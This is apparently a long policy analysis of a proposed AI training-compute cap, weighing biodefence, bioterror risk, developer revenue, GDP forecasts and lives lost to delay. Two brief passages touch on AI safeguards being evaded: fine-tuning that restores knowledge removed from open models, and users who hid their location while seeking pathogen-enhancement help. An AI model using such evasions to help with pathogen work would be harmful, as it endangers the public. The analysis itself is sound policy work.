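A cap might also target the wrong models. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) argues that slowing frontier models probably won't prevent biological threats, because the most important design tools are not chatbots. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks these tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but not invent new ones from scratch or work without the laboratory supply chain. The tools have improved most in reliability. He estimates that one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that once needed a large one.

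Halstead also thinks, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, that such tools could pose greater risks than chatbots and that they need a separate policy. Nearly all of them would stay legal even under MIRI's ceiling, and many can no longer be withdrawn because they have been openly released. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers have tried to leave dangerous knowledge out of open models, but researchers have shown that fine-tuning, which takes little computation, can restore some of it.

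General-purpose models still matter because they can run the specialised tools for people who couldn't do so themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that this could lower the skill an attacker needs and let sophisticated attackers do more harm. Existing agents don't do this reliably. Of the 15 models that Cai and colleagues tested on a sensitive protein-design task, only one got each of the eight steps fully right at least once. Multiplying its success rates for each step gives it less than a 3% chance of getting all eight right in a row. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, were worse than the best closed ones on most steps. A cap signed now would prevent much of the improvement that would otherwise follow.

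Safeguards can also prevent some attacks. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a risky biology request to Fable 5, they send it to a less capable model, which hinders some legitimate researchers. The safer the public versions of frontier models are, the fewer attacks remain for a cap to prevent. In the illustrative case, safeguards that prevented 20% of attacks without weakening defences would lower the total to 92, while a cap that prevented the same number would raise it to 101.2. Real safeguards hinder some defenders, so the true gap would be smaller. Safeguards also don't work on models whose parameters are public, and a cap would at least stop developers from releasing stronger ones.

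For MIRI's ceiling, an *a* between 10% and 50% seems defensible, though this range is a judgement rather than a measurement. The upper end is plausible only if future agents are much more useful to attackers than present ones and safeguards fail fairly often.

### How much worse outbreaks would become

The value of *d* depends on how good defences would be without a cap. Suppose better defences would cut the damage of an outbreak by 30%, from 100 to 70, and a third of this improvement needs models above the cap. With the cap, damage would be 80 instead of 70, so *d* is about 14%. If only a tenth of the improvement needs such models, *d* is about 4%.

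For the next few years, the lower share seems more accurate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides an American biodefence strategy into prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Much of that consists of monitoring networks, laboratory rules, supply chains and funding. The defensive programmes with the best evidence so far also depend least on frontier models.

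Existing models can take over much of the office work in biosecurity. About half the tasks in the jobs of the nine biosecurity experts interviewed for *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* seemed well suited to automation, such as gathering information from papers, reviewing safety forms and writing summaries. A 2026 model can do these tasks far better than the models of 2024, when the interviews took place, and it would remain available under a cap.

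The strongest evidence that a frontier model helps defenders comes from an exercise with Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's September system card. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant-disease specialist from those of teams without one. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is only their opinion, because no team attempted it without the model. The exercise does suggest that Mythos 5.1 can partly make up for a shortage of specialists, which would be valuable in an emergency, but the model would still be available under a cap.

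In the Bundibugyo outbreak, Oxford's vaccine took 28 weeks to enter its efficacy trial, so a *d* of 10% would mean losing nearly three weeks. At a steady death rate, each extra week of delay adds at most 3.6% to the deaths. In an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, however, one lost week could mean 41% more infections by the time the response begins. A small delay could therefore add many infections in the fastest outbreaks, which are the ones people fear most.

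Suppose *d* is 5% and the cap prevents half of all attacks. On Righetti's central estimate, total biological risk rises by about 2.7%. If AI also helps people discover viruses, the total falls by 2.5%. At the top of his range, it falls by 21%. For most plausible values, the cap would therefore change biological risk only slightly, and could raise or lower it. The biological case for a cap rests mainly on the possibility that attacks are far more dangerous than the central estimates imply.

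### Whether defence can keep up with attack

MIRI believes that possibility is serious. Scher and colleagues argue that advanced AI will probably make some weapons, possibly including biological ones, cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first. For instance, if AI can find weaknesses in computer systems, it will probably be able to attack some important systems before anyone repairs them.

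In the model, MIRI's argument means that better defences would do little against a deliberate attack, so losing them would worsen only natural outbreaks and accidents. With the illustrative numbers and an *a* of 20%, the total would be 32 + 66, or 98, rather than 101.2, and the break-even *a* would fall from 23% to 15%. This strengthens the case for a cap but doesn't make it overwhelming, because people would still suffer the natural outbreaks.

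Some evidence supports MIRI's pessimism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI built for defence can speed up attacks. If so, the exemptions that would reduce *d* might also reduce *a*.

Kaelber disagrees about the order of events and thinks AI biology tools are on course to deliver cures before harms, unlike nuclear fission, which produced a bomb before a power station. He also expects near-term attacks to use altered versions of known viruses, so the main defence would be the ability to stop ordinary pandemics. If so, losing defensive capability would make attacks worse as well, and the original model applies. But an attacker needs none of the trials, factories and delivery staff that a vaccine requires.

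Amodei's position points to a much larger *d*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. Suppose that without a cap, defences would eventually cut the damage from outbreaks by 80%, and that a third of that reduction needs models above the cap. Outbreaks would then be more than twice as damaging with the cap as without it. If we start from the illustrative 40 for attacks and 60 for natural outbreaks, the figure for natural outbreaks alone would rise to 140, which is more than the original total, so even eliminating attacks would not make up for the increase.

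Nobody has shown that AI will improve defences that much, and Amodei runs a company that sells the models. But anyone who expects AI to transform medicine should also expect a long-lasting cap to weaken biodefence badly. People who doubt that AI will transform medicine have less reason to fear such a cap, though they may also doubt that AI will transform weapons.

### What this implies for a ceiling

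Raising or lowering the ceiling changes *a* and *d* together. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would at first neither prevent attacks nor weaken defences, whereas MIRI's 10^24 would immediately start to do both. The choice between them more clearly affects the size of the net effect than whether the cap raises or lowers the total risk.

Neither would restrict the specialised tools that worry Kaelber and Halstead. A cap low enough to restrict them, perhaps 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological data, would also restrict tools that design vaccines. For biology alone, it seems better to control the steps that only an attacker needs to take, for example by screening DNA orders and restricting access to the most dangerous data and tools. MIRI could accept this and still want its cap, because biological weapons are not its main reason for proposing one.

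### Attackers outside the agreement

A cap restricts defenders in every country that signs, but some attackers might get around it by using models from countries outside the agreement. If a cap obeyed everywhere would prevent 30% of attacks, but a third of those could go ahead this way, *a* falls to 20% while *d* stays at 10%. In the illustrative case, total risk then rises from 100 to 101.2 instead of falling to 96.8.

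Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose restricting exports of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting projects by other means.

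Amodei, by contrast, thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would instead slow frontier development through legislation in democratic countries, cooperation with China on safety and continued limits on chip exports. This slower pace would still give defenders better models sooner than a cap would, but attackers would also get them sooner unless the safeguards held.

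For biology, whether attackers can get hold of a model matters more than which country trained it. Few terrorist groups could train a frontier model, so they would depend on one that somebody published, sold or failed to protect. Kaelber mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic could detect them because the requests went through its servers, which would not have happened if the users had run an open model on their own machines. Even a government that refuses to sign a cap might agree not to release such models publicly, since its own population would be at risk too.

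### What a delay is worth

A cap may only delay dangerous models, especially if it leaves research legal. Suppose that without a cap, models that double the probability of an attack appear two years after signing, and the better defences they lead to take another five years to reach people. Under MIRI's ceiling with research still legal, capped developers would reach the same level 6.7 years later, as in the example about drug trials. The world would spend an extra 6.7 years at today's level of risk and then go through the same five dangerous years.

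Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether the present is safer than the eventual world with better attackers and better defences. Suppose the expected loss in that eventual world is 100 a year. Suppose also that the expected loss from attacks is half as large today, but that weaker defences make all outbreaks 10% more damaging. If attacks account for 40 of the 100, the present loss is 1.1 × (20 + 60), or 88 a year, so the delay reduces the total loss by about 80. If attacks account for only 10, the present loss is 1.1 × (5 + 90), or 104.5 a year, so the delay increases the total loss by about 30.

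These totals assume that nobody uses the extra time. In the dangerous years, when attackers have the new models but the defences have not arrived, the loss is 110 a year. If governments used the delay to prepare and cut that period from five years to two, the total loss would fall by 30. That would just cancel the added loss from the delay in the second case and increase the benefit in the first.

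*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general principle. Some technologies reduce the risks of others or can replace them, as low-emission energy can replace fossil fuels. Governments can therefore reduce risk by bringing forward protective technologies and, where necessary, delaying dangerous ones. To do so, they must be able to tell the two apart in advance and have some control over when each arrives.

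A plain training cap is a poor way to put defences ahead of attacks, because it delays every model above a certain size, whether the model would help attackers or defenders. Its effect on that balance depends on what else governments do. A cap would not delay sewage sampling, vaccine factories or stocks of protective equipment, so a government that paid for them during the delay would improve its defences relative to attacks. If a government signed the cap and did nothing else, the cap would lower its risk only if today's models leave it safer than more capable ones would.

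Chan and colleagues describe a version of the principle that would need no cap. It would speed up pathogen surveillance and the testing of new defences, and give qualified defenders privileged access to frontier models. Any period when only defenders have a model would reduce the damage from outbreaks without increasing the number of attacks. This depends on keeping the model secure and choosing its users well. Insiders would be a particular problem because they can get past many of the checks. An agreement with a cap could allow something similar by exempting a few closely supervised models for biodefence. MIRI would probably object to exempting a general AI scientist, though that might be the most useful kind of model.

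## Losses in company revenue and economic output

Companies pay for AI mainly to help with writing software, accounting and other office work, rather than medicine or biodefence. They now spend enough that opponents of a training cap can point to hundreds of billions of dollars at risk. But several of the sums opponents quote count the same money at different points, and part of the revenue that one firm loses would go to another.

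### What each sum measures

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a tax-advice app. The app's maker pays an AI developer $40 to use a model, and the developer pays a cloud company $25 to run it. The three firms report combined revenue of $165, but the customer bought only $100 worth of advice. National output, or gross domestic product (GDP), avoids this double-counting by adding up each firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. Here those amounts are $60, $15 and $25, which total $100.

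GDP already includes profits, which are part of value added, so adding lost profits to lost GDP counts them twice. Adding a fall in share prices to lost profits also counts the same loss twice, because a share price is roughly what investors think a company's future profits are worth today. Investment, such as building a data centre, raises GDP in the year it happens, but the owner gains only if the data centre later earns more than it cost.

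GDP leaves out consumer surplus. If a customer pays $100 for tax advice but would have paid up to $130, the extra $30 of benefit doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

Even the $100 overstates the loss if the app disappears, because the customer would spend the money on something else, perhaps an accountant, and the programmers and chips would do other work. The economy loses only the difference in value between the app and whatever replaces it.

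### What the developers earn

The most reliable revenue figures are in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November before a planned public share sale. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but it gave investors its third-quarter results in November and the press obtained them. The table's figures for Anthropic come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and those for OpenAI come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

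| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI, revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic, operating result | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating result | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. Their figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Even if all their customers were American, their revenue would equal about a third of 1% of American GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion.

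Revenue shifts quickly between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter, when its revenue grew by 144%. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed to 47%, while OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue (the current monthly pace scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the weak debut of GPT-6.2 as the main cause.

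When a developer releases a disappointing model, some of the sales it loses go to rivals. A cap on every developer would hold them all back, so the industry would probably lose a smaller share of its revenue than one company does when it alone falls behind. If some countries stayed outside the agreement, however, sales could move to developers there, and the countries inside would lose that income even though the world as a whole did not.

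Reported losses are an even worse guide than revenue to what a training cap would cost. Anthropic lost $80.75 billion on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that loss involved no cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and it recorded a loss when the company's rising value made those notes more valuable. A training cap that made Anthropic less valuable could have reduced this part of the loss.

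### How much revenue depends on new models

According to Azhar's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Customers use the newest model because it is available. If a cap meant that no newer one appeared, most of them would presumably keep paying for the one they had, so the figure doesn't imply that a cap would eliminate 80% of revenue within six months.

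A cap mainly threatens growth. Suppose that revenue would grow G-fold without a cap, and that a share n of the growth would come from newly trained models. The rest would come from new customers and wider use of existing models. The cap then removes this share of the revenue that developers would have had:

n(G − 1) / G

If revenue would have doubled in a year and half the growth depended on new models, the cap removes 25% of that year's expected revenue. The loss is 10% if new models account for 20% of the growth, and 40% if they account for 80%. If revenue would have doubled every year for three years and half the growth depended on new models, the loss in the third year is 44%. The longer the cap lasts, the closer the lost share of revenue gets to the share of growth that depended on new models.

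Nobody has measured n, and the evidence is mixed. *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI's rebound that quarter came as demand picked up for its newer models and its business products. Dina also mentions aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents, which don't necessarily require a new model. Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much, but that increase reflects both better models and more staff using them for more things. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 for n is about as narrow as this evidence supports. That range implies that between 60% and 90% of the first year's expected revenue could continue on models already in use.

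Competition could still reduce that revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million between the second and third quarters to price reductions and contractual discounts. If a cap stopped developers from offering better models, they might compete harder on price. Their revenue would fall, but their customers would keep the money, making it a transfer rather than a loss to the economy.

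New models can also create value that revenue figures don't include. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A company that runs 1,000 tasks a month at $10 each might run 2,000 at $6 each. Anthropic's monthly revenue from the company would then rise by $2,000, from $10,000 to $12,000. The company would save $4 on each of the first 1,000 tasks and gain about $2 on average from each of the others, which are worth between $6 and $10 to it. Its total gain would be about $6,000 a month, three times Anthropic's extra revenue. If a cap had kept Opus 5.5 off the market, counting only lost sales would have left out most of the harm.

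A cap might raise profits at first. In the first half of 2026, serving models to customers cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is about 15% of revenue, which leaves the margin of about 85% that Palazzolo highlights in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Total spending on computing was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so about $6.5 billion went to other uses, mostly research and training. (Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, more than the $8.9 billion total, so the two figures must be defined differently.) If a cap had halved that $6.5 billion, Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion for the half-year would have been a profit of about $2.6 billion, but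 its growth would later have slowed.

### Data centres and share prices

Some losses would happen only once, when governments announced the cap or soon afterwards. The largest technology companies have built data centres expecting ever bigger models. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by those four and Oracle, though that includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

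Anthropic alone has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $121 billion of this is for Google's cloud, and Google will spend part of that on its own data centres. Adding Anthropic's commitments to Google's capital spending would therefore count some of the same money twice.

These data centres would keep some of their value under a cap, because people could still run existing models in them. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and would have earned $12 billion over its life, in today's money. If it earned only $7 billion under a cap, the loss would be $5 billion. The owner might also report a $3 billion write-down and see its market value fall by $5 billion, but both would reflect the same lost earnings. Money that companies had not yet spent would not be lost, because they could build something else with it.

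The big four will have spent about $1.15 trillion over 2025 and 2026. If a cap made a fifth of what they built worthless, the loss would be $230 billion, or 0.7% of a year's American GDP. The fifth is a guess. The share could be higher under MIRI's draft, which would make owners switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify, and it would fall over time because chips become outdated within several years anyway.

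The larger danger may be financial. Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill no matter how little customers use Claude, but most customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. As of June 2026, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) says the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. A cap that froze its revenue at the third-quarter rate would leave it with about $68 billion a year. If Anthropic then failed to pay, the cloud companies and their lenders would bear part of the loss.

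Investors are already nervous. On 4 December 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 8% and the Nasdaq by 2.4% after the report that OpenAI was missing its targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Not all of the fall was due to OpenAI, because a separate report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing appeared at about the same time. A treaty to halt frontier training would be much worse news for these companies. Roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

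If AI-linked shares fell by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10%. For a market worth $70 trillion, that is $7 trillion. Most of this sum would be the same lost future profits, measured as a fall in share value. The additional cost would come from shareholders spending less. Economists usually estimate that people spend a few cents less each year for every dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, spending would fall by $210 billion, or about 0.7% of GDP, until the economy adjusted. Central banks could offset some of this by cutting interest rates. If AI shares are overpriced, some of the fall would have happened without a cap.

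### What users gain beyond the price

Many people pay little or nothing for AI, so revenue is a poor measure of its value to them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis (2025) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or about $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million adult users. That is more than ten times what the main developers earned from American users. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the figure at $172 billion by early 2026.

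Surveys of this kind depend on people knowing what they would miss, and their answers may change once everyone else has given the product up too. They also measure the loss of AI entirely, which no training cap would require. Under a cap, consumers would lose the part of future growth in surplus that needs better models. If better models accounted for half the $75 billion increase since 2024, and more people using AI more often accounted for the rest, a cap at the start of that period would have cost American consumers about $38 billion a year by the end of it.

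An analyst can add this consumer surplus to lost GDP because the two don't overlap. Adding the time that employees save at work would count it twice, since it eventually shows up in the employer's output.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on output

Economists disagree enormously about how much AI will add to output, mainly because they make different assumptions about which tasks it will do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu makes the best-known low estimate. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes by the average saving on each:

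productivity gain = share of tasks × cost saving per task

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that companies will find it worthwhile to use for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. From early experiments, he estimates that AI saves 27% of labour costs on a task, or about 14.4% of total costs once he allows for equipment and other expenses. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He lowers this to 0.53% because the remaining tasks will probably be harder than those in the experiments.

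The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If AI could help with 40% of tasks, companies used it for half of those, and it cut the total cost of the tasks where it was used by 20%, the gain would be 4%, about six times as much. *AI and Growth* (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024) applies Acemoglu's method to figures from a wider range of studies and estimates that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the median adds up to about 7%, a reasonable central estimate.

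Nearly all of the 0.66% productivity gain that Acemoglu estimates comes from AI that existed or was close to existing when he wrote. He leaves out new scientific discoveries and doesn't assume that models improve greatly. Companies could keep adopting the AI he counts under a cap, so most of that gain would remain. His estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a cap would cost little than the 0.66% figure alone suggests, provided one also accepts his doubts about future models.

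Anthropic's own figure is much higher but also concerns existing models. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude's estimates implied that AI typically reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted models of that generation over ten years, American labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year. In January 2026 it lowered the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks that Claude fails to complete.

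The estimate doesn't count the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after a conversation, which is a large omission. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust estimates that leave this time out. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude. But even if the true gain is only half the revised figure, existing models could add about 5% to American productivity over a decade, and a cap would leave most of that gain in place.

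Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) gives a high estimate based on a very different assumption, that AI will eventually be able to do every task people do. In GATE, investment buys chips, which together with better methods raise effective compute. Larger training runs then let AI take over more tasks, which increases output and pays for more investment. Annual growth can rise well above 10% long before AI does every task. Epoch AI intends GATE for exploring assumptions and warns against reading its results as precise forecasts.

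| Estimate | Gain in output or productivity | Main source of the gain | Share a cap would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.5–0.7% over ten years | Use of existing or imminent AI | Small |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024), median | About 7% over ten years | The same, with larger inputs | Small to moderate |
| Anthropic (revised 2026) | 10–13% over ten years | Use of current models everywhere | Small |
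| GATE (2025) | Growth can exceed 10% a year | Ever larger training runs | Nearly all |

The last column is a judgement, because none of these studies modelled a cap. The size of an estimate alone is a poor guide to the loss from a cap. The gain Anthropic estimates is at least fifteen times Acemoglu's, yet a cap might remove little of either. In GATE, however, a cap would interrupt the step that drives the growth.

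### What current models have yet to deliver

Companies have made only limited use of the models they already have. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. Even companies that pay for Claude's business version spend an average of less than $75 a month on each user who doesn't write code.

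If people who use AI every day save 5% of their working time, about two hours a week, then daily use by 16% of employees saves 0.8% of all working hours, and daily use by half of employees would save 2.5%. Labour makes up roughly 60% of costs, so the extra 1.7% of hours would be worth about 1% of output, or about $320 billion a year in the United States, without any new model.

This unclaimed value does not directly offset the cost of a cap, because companies would have adopted current models even without the cap. But a cap might encourage adoption, because companies could redesign their work around a model without worrying that a better one would soon replace it. Slow adoption also means that the economy would take years to benefit fully from any model the cap prevented, so the early losses would be smaller than the capability lag suggests.

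A more pessimistic reading of the same figures is that adoption may be slow because current models make too many mistakes to work unsupervised, and because employees in many jobs rarely need what the models offer. If so, much of the $320 billion will stay out of reach until better models arrive, and a cap would delay it. McKinsey's flat 37% is compatible with either reading. Surveys of why companies stop using AI after trying it would help more in deciding between them than further counts of how many have started.

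### Five years without the extra growth

Suppose the American economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that AI adds one percentage point. Half of this comes from wider use of existing models and the other half from frontier progress. A cap removes the second half for five years, so growth is 2.5% instead of 3%. Adding up the missing half-points suggests that output ends 2.5% lower than it would have been. With compounding, the gap is slightly smaller:

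1 − (1.025 / 1.03)^5 = 2.4%

In the fifth year, output would still be 13% higher than when the cap began, but 2.5% lower than it would have been without the cap. In a $32 trillion economy, that gap is $800 billion. Adding the gaps of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% from the earlier years brings the total loss to 7.5% of one year's output, or about $2.4 trillion.

The total then depends mostly on what happens after the cap ends. The table adds up the yearly gaps as a share of one year's output, weighting all years equally.

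| After year five | Gap in year ten | Total loss after ten years | Total loss after twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output recovers immediately | None | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Output catches up over five years | None | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Growth recovers but output never catches up | 2.5% | 20% | 45% |
| The cap stays in force | 5% | 27.5% | 105% |

Catching up requires growth above the baseline rate for a time. This would be easier if researchers had kept improving their methods during the cap and companies had kept their chips, since developers could then quickly train the models they had missed. After an agreement like MIRI's, which also restricts research and chip design, they would have to rebuild much of that capacity first. The third row seems more likely in that case, and its total after twenty years is more than three and a half times the second row's. Even a full recovery would not replace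 the output already lost.

The half-point is the most doubtful assumption. After five years, output would be 0.35% lower if frontier progress added only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, the entire gain Acemoglu estimates from AI, but about 37% lower if it added ten points, which is possible in GATE. In that case, no plausible error in the other assumptions would matter much.

A higher cap would also reduce the loss. With the frontier at 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^27 would restrict nobody for the first 1.7 years, so it would block only 3.3 years of frontier growth, and the gap after five years would be at most about 1.7%. Under any cap, slow adoption would delay part of the loss until after the cap ended. If a new model takes two years to affect output, only three years of losses, or 1.5%, would have appeared by year five, and the gap would keep widening for two years after governments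 lifted the cap.

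## Weighing lives and income lost to delay against catastrophe averted

Estimates of the losses from a training cap are measured in drug launches, deaths and dollars. Comparing these losses with the catastrophe the cap is meant to prevent requires a common unit. It also requires knowing the chance of the catastrophe without a cap and how much the cap would reduce it, and nobody has measured either.

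### The claim that ten years would cost 680 million lives

In an online debate about pausing AI, one commenter calculated that a ten-year pause would kill about 680 million people, or 8.3% of those now alive. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035, so the commenter used an average of 68 million and assumed that AI could have saved them all. The commenter then supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that the pause would halve it. On these assumptions, the pause would lower the risk of dying from AI by 1 percentage point for people alive today, but expose them to an 8.3% risk of dying from something AI could have prevented. By the same comparison, even a two-year pause would do more harm than good, because about 1.6% of the population would die during it.

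In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) also argues for speeding AI up, mainly because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to billions of people alive now.

The arithmetic is correct, but it requires AI to prevent every death from the first day of the decade. The first-day part matters less than it seems. If a pause moves the start of life-saving treatment from 2040 to 2050, the world still loses ten years of it, only later. Assuming that AI would prevent every death matters far more. A better estimate is

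lives lost = deaths per year × share preventable × years of delay

The share of deaths should include only those that models above the cap would prevent and that nothing available under the cap could. A share of 1% is about 680,000 deaths a year, slightly more than malaria causes, and 10% is nearly 7 million, about two-thirds of all cancer deaths. Reaching 50% or more would probably require treatments for ageing itself, because most people now die of age-related disease. Amodei's forecast that AI will soon cure most major diseases belongs at that end of the range.

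The delay can also differ in length from the agreement. In the earlier drug example, the delay was 6.7 years under MIRI's ceiling with research still legal, and five months under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. If the agreement also stops research on training methods, the delay lasts as long as the agreement does. The table gives deaths in millions, based on the commenter's figure of 68 million a year.

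| Share preventable only with models above the cap | 5 months' delay | 6.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| 10% | 3 | 46 | 68 | 200 |
| 50% | 14 | 230 | 340 | 1,020 |
| 100% | 28 | 460 | 680 | 2,040 |

For the next decade or two, 1% to 10% seems the most defensible range for the share of deaths AI would prevent, given how little it has yet improved success rates in phase 2 trials. A ten-year delay would then lead to between 7 and 68 million additional deaths. Even if the 680 million estimate is rejected, the loss could still be large, since the upper figure is close to the death toll of the Second World War.

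Counting deaths also treats unequal losses as equal. A woman saved from cancer at 78 by a new drug may live another ten years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person alive today. If each prevented death adds ten years, four of them equal one death from extinction. The full 680 million then amounts to 2.1% of the population, which is more than the 1% the commenter set against it, but a 10% share amounts to only 0.2%, which favours the pause. The commenter saw this problem and assumed that AI would greatly lengthen lives, so the case against the pause depends on AI slowing or reversing ageing.

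### Lives and income in the same unit

Governments already compare deaths with money when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they have paid $10 million to prevent one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, uses that figure, which is typical of American agencies. For an average American, avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

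1% × $10 million = $100,000

The payment is more than a year's output per person, which is about $85,000. Jones points out that this is less strange than it looks, because the payment protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

We can run the same calculation backwards to find how much risk a cap must remove to justify its cost. Suppose a five-year cap lowers American growth by half a percentage point and output takes five more years to catch up. We estimated that loss earlier at 12.5% of one year's output, or $4 trillion. That is about $12,000 for each of 340 million people, so the cap is worth this loss if it reduces everyone's risk of death by 0.12 percentage points.

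Lost medical progress adds to the lost output. About 3 million Americans die each year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life at around $250,000, so a treatment that gives someone ten more years is worth $2.5 million. The table adds the two losses, assuming that medicine falls behind by the full length of the cap. The twenty-year rows use the earlier case in which the cap stays in force, and count lost output only up to year twenty.

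| Length of cap | Deaths preventable only above the cap | Lost output | Lost lives | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1%, ten years gained each | $4 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 0.13 points |
| 5 years | 10%, ten years gained each | $4 trillion | $3.8 trillion | 0.23 points |
| 5 years | All, forty years gained each | $4 trillion | $150 trillion | 4.5 points |
| 20 years | 1%, ten years gained each | $34 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 1.0 points |
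| 20 years | 10%, ten years gained each | $34 trillion | $15 trillion | 1.4 points |
| 20 years | All, forty years gained each | $34 trillion | $600 trillion | 19 points |

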